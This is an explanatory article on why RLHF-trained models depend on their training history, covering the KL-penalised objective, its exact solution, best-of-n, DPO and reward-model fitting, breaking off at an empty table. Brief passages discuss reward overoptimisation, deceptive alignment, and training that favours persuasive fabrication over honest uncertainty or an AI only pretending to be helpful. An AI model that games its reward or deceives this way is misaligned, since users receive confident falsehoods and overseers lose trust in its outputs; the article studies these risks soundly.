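# Why models trained by RLHF are hard to analyse: dependence on the training history

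## What RLHF does, and what it means for the result to depend on the path

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements of their answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The field's primary reference, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is a 2017 experiment in which Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using human comparisons of stretches of play. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard three-step recipe in 2022, and ChatGPT made it famous later that year.

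The RLHF training objective can be written in one line and has an exact mathematical solution, but a real run usually produces a different model. That model also depends on the weights the run began with, which answers people happened to compare, the path the optimiser took and the order of the training stages. Someone who knows the objective completely may therefore still be unable to predict the model.

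### One training run

RLHF starts from a base model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model is trained to continue text, so it does not reliably answer questions. Engineers address this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, again by next-token prediction. According to Lambert, the InstructGPT recipe used roughly 10,000 such examples. The later steps start from the resulting checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights.

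The model then generates two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected these choices. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. Those working on helpfulness picked the better response, while those trying to provoke harm picked the more harmful one. The helpfulness conversations therefore tended to improve as they went on, and the others tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues believe this difference caused subtle problems later in training. Lambert stresses that a chosen response need not be good in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative.

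A choice is not a number, and reinforcement learning needs a number. The reward model supplies it. Engineers usually take the SFT model, add a small layer that outputs a single score r(x, y) for response y to prompt x, and fit the whole to the recorded choices. The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Where the person chose y⁺ and rejected y⁻, the loss is

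−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of one point gives the leader 73%. If the person did choose the leader, the loss is 0.31; if not, it is 1.31, and training pulls the scores towards the opposite order. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score has meaning only next to another score.

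In the last step the language model becomes the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here it is a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. Training tries to

maximise over π:  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

E is the average over prompts from the training set and over responses that the policy itself generates. π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen model, usually the SFT checkpoint. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy by averaging log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Suppose the reference policy gives some response a probability of 1% and the policy has raised it to 10%. The log-ratio is about 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts about 0.23 from that response's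 reward.

The KL penalty exists because the reward model only approximates human judgement. If a model is trained hard enough against the reward model, its score keeps rising after its true quality has begun to fall, which researchers call overoptimisation. But the penalty constrains the model only loosely. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* points out that a model has enough parameters to change substantially while still satisfying the constraint on the data used to measure it.

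Averaging over every possible response is infeasible, so a policy-gradient method samples some responses, scores them, and subtracts a baseline such as the average score for that prompt. It then shifts the weights so that responses above the baseline become more probable and those below it less so. For a response y to a prompt x, the step is proportional to A · ∇ log π(y|x), where A is the score minus the baseline and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in weight space that makes y more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm most people associate with early RLHF, adds a clipping rule that limits how much a large change to the policy on one batch can improve the training objective. The updated policy then generates new responses and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of batches.

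### Same objective, different history

Path dependence here means that two training runs with the same stated objective but different histories produce models that behave differently. The Alignment Forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines it more broadly, as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. The strength of the effect is still disputed, and *How likely is deceptive alignment?* treats both high and low path dependence as realistic possibilities.

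Two teams can write down the same RLHF objective, with the same β and the same preference data, but use a different model as the reference policy π_ref, because each has frozen its own SFT checkpoint. The objective itself then depends on each model's training history.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran an experiment that fits the definition closely. They took one partly trained model with a billion parameters and made six branches, which differed only in the last 500 million tokens each was trained on before SFT. One branch was trained on generic web text and another on safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of them. Every branch then went through identical SFT and an identical round of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

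After SFT, the web and safety branches scored within about a point of each other on refusals, capability and instruction following. DPO then cut the web branch's rate of refusing harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points and the safety branch's by 24.0, a gap of 8.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.9 over three seeds. A reinforcement-learning run with rewards based on arithmetic answers produced the same kind of divergence. A developer could not have predicted either result from any test the researchers ran after SFT. But the model was small, the branches forked early, and the effect nearly disappeared when the final window shrank to a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training. It would therefore be rash to assume the same 8.2-point gap in a large commercial model.

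Training histories can differ in the starting weights or only in the random seed. The seed determines, among other things, the order of the training examples, the initial values of any newly added layer and, in reinforcement learning, which responses the policy samples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on sets of five models trained with the same data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the harmfulness score could come out at 0.73 or 0.82. Some of that spread probably comes from randomness in generating the test answers.

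Changing the random seed does not always change the result much. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), coding accuracy varied across three reinforcement-learning seeds with a standard deviation of half a point or less for a 32-billion-parameter model, and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Stable accuracy does not show that the models behave alike in other respects, as the matched checkpoints of Lu and colleagues demonstrate.

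Controlling one source of randomness may not help much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares small models trained from scratch. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Every other claim about the effect of training history has to be judged against the variation between reruns like these. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been comparing recipes on the assumption that repeating one would give the same score. When the researchers repeated one recipe with new seeds, training variance was about twice as large as the usually quoted error bar.

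The order of data and stages can differ too. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model in two ways before an identical stage of on-policy distillation, in which a stronger teacher model grades every token the student writes. The copy given a short round of SFT finished distillation with 35.4% average accuracy on seven mathematics and science benchmarks. The copy given a round of reinforcement learning started distillation ahead, at 38.5%, but finished at 28.4%. Studying a single sequence of stages cannot reveal such effects, because the effects of the last stage are mixed with those of earlier ones. For that reason, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences, including a pair that swaps the order of DPO and reinforcement learning.

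In reinforcement learning, unlike in SFT on a fixed dataset, the policy affects its own later training signal, because only responses that it generates receive a score. Suppose a prompt has one excellent kind of answer, which one policy produces once in a thousand attempts and another once in ten. With four samples per prompt, the first policy has a 0.4% chance of producing it on a given pass and the second a 34% chance. The same reward model would give both policies the same reward for that answer, but the first will rarely receive it.

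The feedback loop grows to include the reward model when developers retrain it on new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs. Bai and colleagues updated both models about once a week and gave each new policy to the crowdworkers. Developers seek out this loop because they want on-policy data, which comes from the current model or a closely related one. Lambert describes such data as particularly important for effective RLHF.

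### What a run carries forward

A training step is a computation that takes in five stored objects, a batch of prompts, perhaps some new human choices, and random numbers. Earlier events in the run can affect this step only if they changed one of the stored objects.

| Carried forward | What leaves its mark on it | How it acts later |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | Every update so far | They determine which responses the model generates, and so which ones receive a score |
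| Reference policy | The engineers' choice of which checkpoint to freeze | It fixes the point from which the KL penalty measures distance |
| Reward model | The particular responses people compared, and their choices | It scores every new response, including kinds that nobody compared |
| Stored preference data | The earlier policies that wrote the responses | It trains the next reward model, or the policy directly in DPO |
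| Optimiser state | Recent gradients | It changes the size and direction of the next update |

PPO also trains a value model, which estimates the reward still to come partway through a response. It fits most naturally under optimiser state. Engineers often reset the optimiser at each new stage, in which case the optimiser state carries history only within a stage. A team can also make later training depend on earlier training by watching a run and lowering β halfway through. But this changes the training recipe, so the comparison is no longer between two runs with the same objective.

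The list helps make it possible to test a claim that an early event shaped the final model. The claim should specify which object carried the effect, so that an experimenter can, in principle, swap that object between two runs and see whether the difference moves with it. The DPO experiment by Lu and colleagues did not include such a swap. In each branch, the SFT checkpoint served as both the policy's starting weights and the reference policy. The branches diverged, but we can't tell how much of the divergence was due to the starting weights and how much to the reference policy.

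### Three questions that people run together

Lambert derives a formula for the optimum of the RLHF objective, which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). The derivation treats the policy π as free to take any shape and does not involve weights, batches or learning rates, so it does not show whether a particular algorithm working from finite samples reaches that optimum. Predicting the model's behaviour from the formula would also require knowing which unexamined responses the reward model scores highly and how probable the reference policy makes them.

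Answering yes to the first question doesn't answer the other two. Much of the confusion about whether RLHF is "well understood" comes from conflating these questions. Both sides can be right when one points to the exact solution and the other points to models that surprise their developers.

Acikgoz and colleagues used distillation to bring a student model's distribution closer to its teacher's. In the student that had first gone through reinforcement learning, the measured divergence fell throughout, but accuracy also fell by ten points. Although distillation is not RLHF, in RLHF too, progress on the quantity that training optimises is weak evidence about whether the model behaves as people wanted.

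### Recipes in 2025 and 2026

Few developers now stop after one pass through the three steps. The main addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the model's answer to a mathematics problem or runs its code, and the result replaces the reward model's score. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) gives the typical sequence for reasoning models as SFT, an optional round of DPO, then RLVR.

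Lambert's account of DeepSeek R1, the model that popularised RLVR, shows how much the training stages can depend on each other. An earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint generated the examples for the first round of SFT, which was followed by large-scale RLVR. The developers then selected about 800,000 of the resulting model's responses for more SFT. A last round of reinforcement learning combined verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with learned preference rewards on general ones. In 2026 several laboratories moved towards training separate specialists and distilling them into one model. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

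With checked rewards, a program tests the answers, so the reward does not depend on which responses people once compared. These runs often don't carry forward a reference policy either. Lambert notes that many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning turn off the KL penalty entirely, and without it the starting model affects the result only through the policy's weights.

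## The exact solution of the RLHF objective and its limits

Lambert's formula for the optimum of the RLHF objective takes only a few lines to derive, and the assumptions behind those lines show where a run's history can affect the result. Take a single prompt x, leave it out of the notation, and treat the reward r(y) as fixed. With the KL divergence written out as a sum over every possible response y, the objective is

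J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] )

This is almost a KL divergence between π and the product in square brackets. The only obstacle is that the products do not add up to one. Call their total Z and divide by it, which gives a proper probability distribution:

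Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* back in leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL( π ‖ π* )

The policy now appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the one best policy and its score is β log Z. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof in an appendix. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same formula by calculus. This derivation also shows that, at the optimum, the reward minus the penalty term, r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)), is the same for every response. If this difference were larger for one response than for the others, shifting some probability towards that response would raise the objective.

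For example, suppose the reference policy gives three responses, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74. Dividing these by their total, 1.98, gives new probabilities of about 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. C was the least likely response and is now the most likely, but only slightly ahead of A, because A started out seven times as likely as C.

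This policy scores log 1.98 = 0.68 on the objective, while the reference policy scores 0.40. A policy that always answers C would get the full reward of 2 minus a penalty of log 10 = 2.30, for a score of −0.30, which is lower than the reference policy's.

C's share depends heavily on β, rising to 0.71 at β = 0.5 and above 0.9999 at β = 0.1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, the optimum does too, and concludes that such a model cannot collapse onto a few answers. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak because a nonzero probability can be tiny, such as A's probability of about one in 70 million at β = 0.1.

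### The reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) recognised the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. A Bayesian starts with prior probabilities, multiplies each by how strongly the evidence favours it, and rescales the results into a posterior. In RLHF, the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) serves as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the KL penalty as a control on the strength of the update. A heavy penalty allows a modest update, and no penalty amounts to an infinite one. Calling exp(r/β) "evidence" is a convention, since nobody observed it and engineers decide its weight when they pick β.

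The Bayesian reading gives the penalty a better justification than caution. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, so it would tell the same story every time it was asked for one. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the search were flawless.

It also divides RLHF into defining a target distribution and getting a model to match it, either of which can fail separately. The formula covers only the target distribution. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account gives little guidance on getting a model to match it, such as how to choose the training settings.

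### Several rounds of training

Bayesian updating does not depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. The same holds for exact RLHF, provided that each round takes the previous round's policy as its new reference policy, a step known as a reference reset. Suppose engineers start from π_0, train on reward r1 with penalty β1, reset the reference, and train on reward r2 with penalty β2. The two rounds give

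π_1(y) = π_0(y) exp( r1(y)/β1 ) / Z_1

π_2(y) = π_0(y) exp( r1(y)/β1 + r2(y)/β2 ) / Z_12

Z_12 is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Z_1 drops out because it is the same for every response. Swapping the rounds only reorders two terms in a sum, so the probabilities stay the same.

Suppose the three-response example has a second reward, which gives A one point and the others none, and β is again 1. After one round, A has a probability of 0.35 if the original reward is applied first and 0.86 if the new one is. After two rounds, the three responses have probabilities of 0.60, 0.17 and 0.23 in either order.

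If the engineers keep π_0 as the reference throughout, the second round's objective contains π_0 and r2 but not r1, so exact optimisation erases the effect of the first round. The result is 0.86, 0.09 and 0.05 if the reward favouring A comes last, and 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37 if it comes first. The effect of the order is completely predictable, because only the last reward affects the result.

Resetting the reference policy every round loosens the penalty even if β stays the same. Two rounds on the same reward with β = 1 give the same policy as one round with β = 0.5, so C's share goes from 0.37 to 0.71.

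In *GIFT*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove a matching identity for the objective itself, which splits into two successive stages whose values of 1/β add up to the original value. They use it to treat SFT as the first stage, in which the demonstrated token gets a reward of one and every other token gets zero. Ordinary SFT is then the limit of an infinitely strong update, which gives every other token a probability of zero. Multiplying zero by exp(r/β) still gives zero, so no reward in the second stage could make those tokens possible again.

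Zhao and colleagues' alternative gives the demonstrated token a finite bonus. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way and then with reinforcement learning averaged 59.6% on six mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 55.1% when ordinary SFT came first. However, real SFT never drives a probability to exactly zero, and they tuned the size of the bonus rather than deriving it from the identity. The result therefore supports the algebra less strongly than it supports the claim that a very sharp first stage hampers the second.

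### Where history gets in

The exact solution still depends on earlier training, which produced both the reference policy and the reward model. But two runs with the same reference policy, reward model and β should end with the same policy, whatever steps they took to get there. If they don't, one of the assumptions behind the derivation has failed.

One assumption is that the reward stays fixed, so the argument about swapping rounds requires both rewards to exist before either round begins. If developers fit the second reward model to answers written by the first round's policy, changing the order of the rounds changes the rewards.

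The exact solution also assumes that training reaches the optimum. Real runs stop after a limited number of noisy steps, and Fan notes that PPO and related algorithms optimise substitute objectives that only approximate the RLHF objective.

His proof also needs β to be above zero. Without a penalty, any policy that produces only top-scoring responses is optimal, and there may be a great many such policies. When a program marks mathematics answers right or wrong, for example, a policy that always gives the same correct solution scores the same as one that produces fifty different correct solutions. In the many reasoning recipes that switch the penalty off, the starting weights and random sampling determine which of these policies training moves towards.

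Unlike the π in the derivation, a real policy uses the same finite set of weights for every prompt, and Korbak and colleagues warn that it may be unable to represent the posterior π*. The identity J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*) still holds, so the best available policy is the one with the smallest divergence from π*. This divergence can have more than one local minimum, in which case the starting point helps determine which one training finds.

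That divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), is called the reverse KL. It heavily penalises a policy for producing responses that π* almost never produces, but penalises it much less for neglecting good responses. A limited model can therefore do well by settling on one cluster of good answers, a failure called mode collapse. The opposite divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), would penalise this neglect, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains that training rarely uses it because it requires samples from π*, which are intractable to draw.

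*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the case where every answer is either right or wrong. As β shrinks, π* approaches the reference policy with its wrong answers filtered out. But if the model cannot represent that filtered distribution, a smaller β pushes it towards policies that are nearly always right because they produce very few different outputs. With a small β, the model therefore loses almost all of the reference policy's variety, which the penalty was supposed to preserve. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction. It does not establish which outputs the model keeps producing, though the model's starting point seems most likely to determine this.

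The last assumption is coverage. The exact solution takes account of every response to every prompt, and training sees only a sample of each.

### What the formula cannot settle in practice

Z is a sum over every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of exactly 100 tokens, which is too many to sum over directly. Training algorithms don't need to compute Z, because it is constant for each prompt and does not affect which policy is best. But a developer who wants to know what π* would do, or how close a trained model has come to it, needs Z or some substitute.

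One can estimate Z by averaging exp(r/β) over samples from the reference policy, but the estimate can be far too low when a rare response has a high reward. Suppose that ordinary responses all have a reward of 0, and that one strange response, which the reference policy writes once in a million attempts, has a reward of 2. With β at 0.1, exp(r/β) for the strange response is exp(20), or about 485 million. This response adds about 485 to Z, while all the others together add 1, so the exact solution gives it 99.8% of the probability. A thousand samples have only a 0.1% chance of including it, and if they don't, the estimate of Z is 1 instead of about 486.

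A prediction based on those samples would be entirely wrong. Training also starts from the reference policy and may never sample the strange response either, in which case the trained model will be far from π*.

The formula treats each prompt separately, but in practice one can solve the problem only on average over a set of prompts, as *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) notes in a footnote. The formula still defines an optimum for a prompt outside that set, but nothing in training pulls the model towards it. The model's behaviour on such a prompt is a side effect of changes that training made to shared weights while optimising for other prompts.

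A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows how this makes the trained model depend on its training history again. The log-odds that the model refuses are u + v on a training prompt and u on a prompt outside training. Suppose the exact solution on the training prompt is a log-odds of 2, which means refusing 88% of the time. Any u and v that add up to 2 give this solution exactly.

Gradient ascent raises u and v by equal amounts here. If it starts from u = 0, v = 0, it ends at u = 1, v = 1, and the model refuses the outside prompt 73% of the time. If it starts from u = 1, v = −1, it ends at u = 2, v = 0, and the model refuses 88% of the time. The two models behave identically on the training prompt both before and after training, so only a test on the outside prompt could tell them apart. Hidden differences of this kind may partly explain why Lu and colleagues' branches scored alike after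 SFT but diverged after DPO.

### Picking the best of n samples

Best-of-n involves no training. The reference policy writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the highest scorer is the output. Beirami and colleagues derive the exact distribution of that output, assuming that no two responses have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y if all n samples do, which has probability F(y)^n. Subtracting the cases where all n samples score lower leaves

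π_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

In the three-response example with n = 4, A wins only if all four samples are A, which has a probability of 0.7^4 = 0.24. B's probability is 0.9^4 − 0.7^4 = 0.42, and C has the remaining 0.34.

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Exact solution, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
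| Exact solution, β = 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 1.15 | 0.47 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 1.10 | 0.47 |

The last two rows are equally far from the reference policy. The exact solution earns slightly more reward because it is the best policy at that distance. The two distributions also have different shapes, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores. If the reward model gave C a score of 200 instead of 2, the last row would stay the same, while the exact solutions would put nearly all the probability on C.

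Researchers usually report the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n−1)/n, which for n = 4 is 0.64 rather than 0.47. An OpenAI post on Goodhart's law gives this formula on the condition that no single response has positive probability, but later papers often left the condition out. Beirami and colleagues proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound. In their simplest case, with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

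The formula is a good approximation when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below one. This condition plausibly holds for long answers, but not for yes-or-no answers. The error matters because researchers compare methods by plotting reward against KL divergence, and overestimating the KL divergence makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

Best-of-n cannot replace training when a large change is wanted, because its KL divergence from the original model grows only with the logarithm of n. OpenAI calculates that reaching 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms) would take about 60,000 samples per answer. Best-of-n is still a good control for RLHF because it changes no weights, which rules out effects from the optimiser and side effects between prompts. If both methods go wrong in the same way with the same reward model, the reward model is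 the most likely cause.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO applies the exact solution in reverse. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

The intractable Z is still there, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference Z cancels. With the policy being trained in place of π*, the reward model's loss from the standard recipe becomes a loss on the policy itself:

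−log σ( β log( π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) ) − β log( π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ) )

This is why DPO needs no separate reward model. It also needs no sampling during training. In the earlier example, the log-ratios of C and B under the exact solution are 1.32 and 0.32. They differ by 1, as the rewards do, which confirms the algebra.

The inversion works for any policy, trained or not. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) uses it to assign an implicit reward to a change in the prompt alone. Any policy that gives non-zero probability to the same responses as the reference policy is therefore the exact solution for some reward, so calling a trained model "optimal" means little unless somebody fixed the reward in advance.

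With a finite set of comparisons, more than one policy often minimises the DPO loss. Suppose people compared only responses A and B, and 73% preferred B. With β = 1, the loss is lowest when B is 0.78 times as probable as A. A policy that gives A, B and a third response probabilities of 0.51, 0.39 and 0.10 meets that condition. So does a policy with probabilities of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90, which usually gives the third response even though nobody judged it.

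In RLHF, the reward model would at least give C a score, though perhaps a bad one, and the KL term would penalise the policy for drifting towards C. DPO compares the policy with the reference policy only on the recorded pairs, so C's probability depends on how the updates made for A and B also affect C, which again depends on the weights. If every judge had preferred B, the loss would keep falling as B became more likely relative to A, so the final policy would depend on how long training ran.

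*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) analyses how finite data affects simple models whose rewards and log-probabilities are linear in a set of features. It assumes perfect optimisation, so none of the error comes from the optimiser. With n comparisons, the error from limited data shrinks like √(d_R/n) for RLHF, where d_R is the number of reward features, and like d_P/(βn) for DPO, where d_P is the number of policy features. DPO's error therefore falls faster as n grows, but it is larger when β is small. Both bounds worsen when the recorded pairs cover some directions in feature space poorly. Large language models are not linear, but their error should also depend on which pairs people happened to compare.

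*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that RLHF and DPO have the same set of optima if optimisation is exact, the optimal policies are representable, and the reward model and policy can express the same set of reward functions. It then tests this equivalence directly by training small Pythia models to summarise posts, with the same SFT checkpoint, human preference data, loss, settings and number of steps. One version is trained on the recorded pairs. The other generates 25 summaries per prompt, which a reward model fitted to the same preferences ranks, and is trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones.

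With GPT-4o as judge, the 1.4-billion-parameter model beat human-written summaries 49.7% of the time when trained on recorded pairs and 56.1% when trained on its own. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 54.9% and 60.8%. The source of the training responses therefore changed the win rate by about six points, whereas the idealised theory predicts no difference. The paper favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one and that a reward model therefore learns more from the same data than a policy does.

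### Is RLHF a way of conditioning the model?

Conditioning a language model on a good outcome means restricting the distribution it learned from text to the cases where that outcome occurs, as one could do by sampling repeatedly and discarding every failure. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues discuss the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which holds that RLHF produces a model of this kind rather than, for example, an agent. If this is true, a developer can reason about the trained model from the pre-trained model and the condition, and the training history hardly matters.

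The case for the hypothesis rests on the exact solution. With a pass-or-fail reward, π* approaches the reference policy filtered to passing responses as β falls. With graded rewards, π* shifts probability towards higher-reward responses without filtering out the rest. Any two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had before training.

That last property bears on a disagreement between Buck (2022) and a commenter, davidad. In the forum post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, Buck doubted that RLHF was a worse way to get helpful work out of a model than prompting or filtering. Davidad disagreed, arguing that human judges approve of an impressive fabrication more readily than an honest "I don't know". Ordinary text that sounds well reasoned also tends to be coherent. Filtering selects from text in which that link still holds, while reinforcement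 learning pushes the model to break it.

Buck replied that RLHF with a KL penalty ends at the reference policy reweighted according to how much the overseer likes each answer, and that this should not generally do more harm than best-of-n. His point is strong for the exact solution, because if the reward depends only on how persuasive an answer is, training doesn't change the share of true answers among equally persuasive answers to a given prompt.

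Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, answered with a counterexample. They imagined a model that blends three modules, in which one optimizes for both truth and persuasiveness, one for truth alone, and one for persuasiveness alone. Filtering the blended outputs for persuasiveness also selects for truth, because the first module raises both. Training the blend for persuasiveness puts all the weight on the most persuasive module. If the third module is even slightly more persuasive than the others, the average truth score drops to zero.

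Paul Christiano pointed out that this model cannot produce the conditioned distribution, and that with a KL penalty the mismatch can arise only from such a limit. Marks had said much the same, and gave the example little weight, since overoptimisation also occurs with best-of-n, where this mechanism cannot operate. But he thought it natural to doubt that a real network could closely match the reweighted distribution. One side was largely arguing about π* and the other about what training finds.

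Another commenter, LawrenceC, raised an objection that applies to π* itself. The example has a million normal sentences with rewards spread between 0 and 100, plus one adversarial sentence to which the reward model mistakenly gives 100,000. Filtering for a reward above 99 yields the bad sentence about once in 10,000 draws. Under the exact solution, if all the sentences start out equally likely, β must exceed about 7,200 to keep the bad sentence's probability below one half. At that setting the best normal sentence becomes less than 2% more likely than the worst, so the model has learned next to nothing. The size of the error matters because exp(r/β) grows exponentially with the reward, while a filter ignores how far a reward exceeds the threshold. RLHF therefore resembles safe filtering only when the reward model doesn't enormously overrate any sentence.

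Hubinger and colleagues regard mode collapse as evidence against the hypothesis, since models trained by reinforcement learning lose variety that they should keep if they were converging on π*. They also ask which condition the model ends up with. Training for helpfulness might produce text conditioned on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", and both would earn the same reward. The difference hardly matters on the training prompts, where the exact solution fixes the probability of every response. But two models that match π* perfectly on those prompts could still end up with different conditions, which can lead to very different behaviour on other prompts.

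## How the reward model depends on the answers it was trained on

The exact solution takes the reward as given, but developers have to fit the reward to people's choices between responses that a model wrote. In the standard recipe, that model is the SFT checkpoint. A different checkpoint would have produced different pairs to compare, which can change the fitted reward even if the people and their preferences stay the same.

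In one idealised case, the reward model does not depend on which answers it was trained on. For any single pair, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches how often people really choose each response. Suppose people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so that some set of scores reproduces all these frequencies, and the reward model is flexible enough to represent those scores. Those scores then minimise the loss on every pair, however often each pair appears. With ample comparisons covering all the responses, two developers who started from different SFT checkpoints would fit the same reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

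When there are few comparisons, or none for some kinds of response, the scores depend on how the reward model extrapolates from the responses people did compare. A problem that is harder to fix arises when no set of scores the reward model can produce gets every pair right, so that reducing errors on some pairs means leaving errors on others. A pair that appears a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as one that appears once, and the model that wrote the responses determines how often each appears. Collecting more data from the same model doesn't change these proportions.

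### How a group of judges breaks the Bradley-Terry model

A group of judges can violate the Bradley-Terry model even if each judge follows it. Suppose half of them score response A two points above B and B two points above C, while the other half are indifferent and pick at random. Overall, A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time. Scores that fit these two rates imply that A beats C 83% of the time, but the actual rate is 74%.

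Averaged preferences can even form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three people and three responses. One person ranks the responses Z, X, Y, another Y, Z, X, and the last X, Y, Z. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

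Preference data come from many people who disagree, so the data should rarely fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) therefore examines what reward a given set of comparisons yields, without assuming that the comparisons follow the model.

### One set of preferences, several rewards

Suppose judges prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, but are split evenly on A and C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two figures would make A the winner over C 98.8% of the time. (Judges with fixed rankings could not produce these numbers, because at least 80% of them would have to rank A above B and B above C. The example needs people who weigh different things in different pairs.)

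Munos and colleagues prove a result that gives the fitted scores almost at once. Let π be the policy that wrote the responses, and let P(y ≻ z) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to z. With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward satisfies

Σ π(z) P(y ≻ z) = Σ π(z) σ( r(y) − r(z) )

for every response y that π can produce, where both sums run over z. The left side is how often y really beats a response drawn from π, and the right side is how often the fitted model predicts that it will. These averages have to match, but the predictions for individual pairs can be wrong as long as the errors cancel.

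If nearly every sampled response is A, almost all the comparisons in the averages are with A. B loses to A 90% of the time, so its score is log 9, or 2.20, below A's. C ties with A, so their scores are equal. The fitted model therefore predicts that C beats B 90% of the time, although B actually wins 90% of their comparisons. The data contain a few direct comparisons of B and C, but too few to affect the fit.

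If nearly every sampled response is B, the fitted reward model scores A 2.20 above B and C 2.20 below B. It correctly predicts the comparisons of A with B and B with C, but wrongly predicts that A almost always beats C.

Only differences between scores matter, so the table sets B's score to zero in each case. The last column shows how one exact RLHF update with β = 1 changes the probability of C relative to A.

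| Responses in the sample | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ratio of C to A after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
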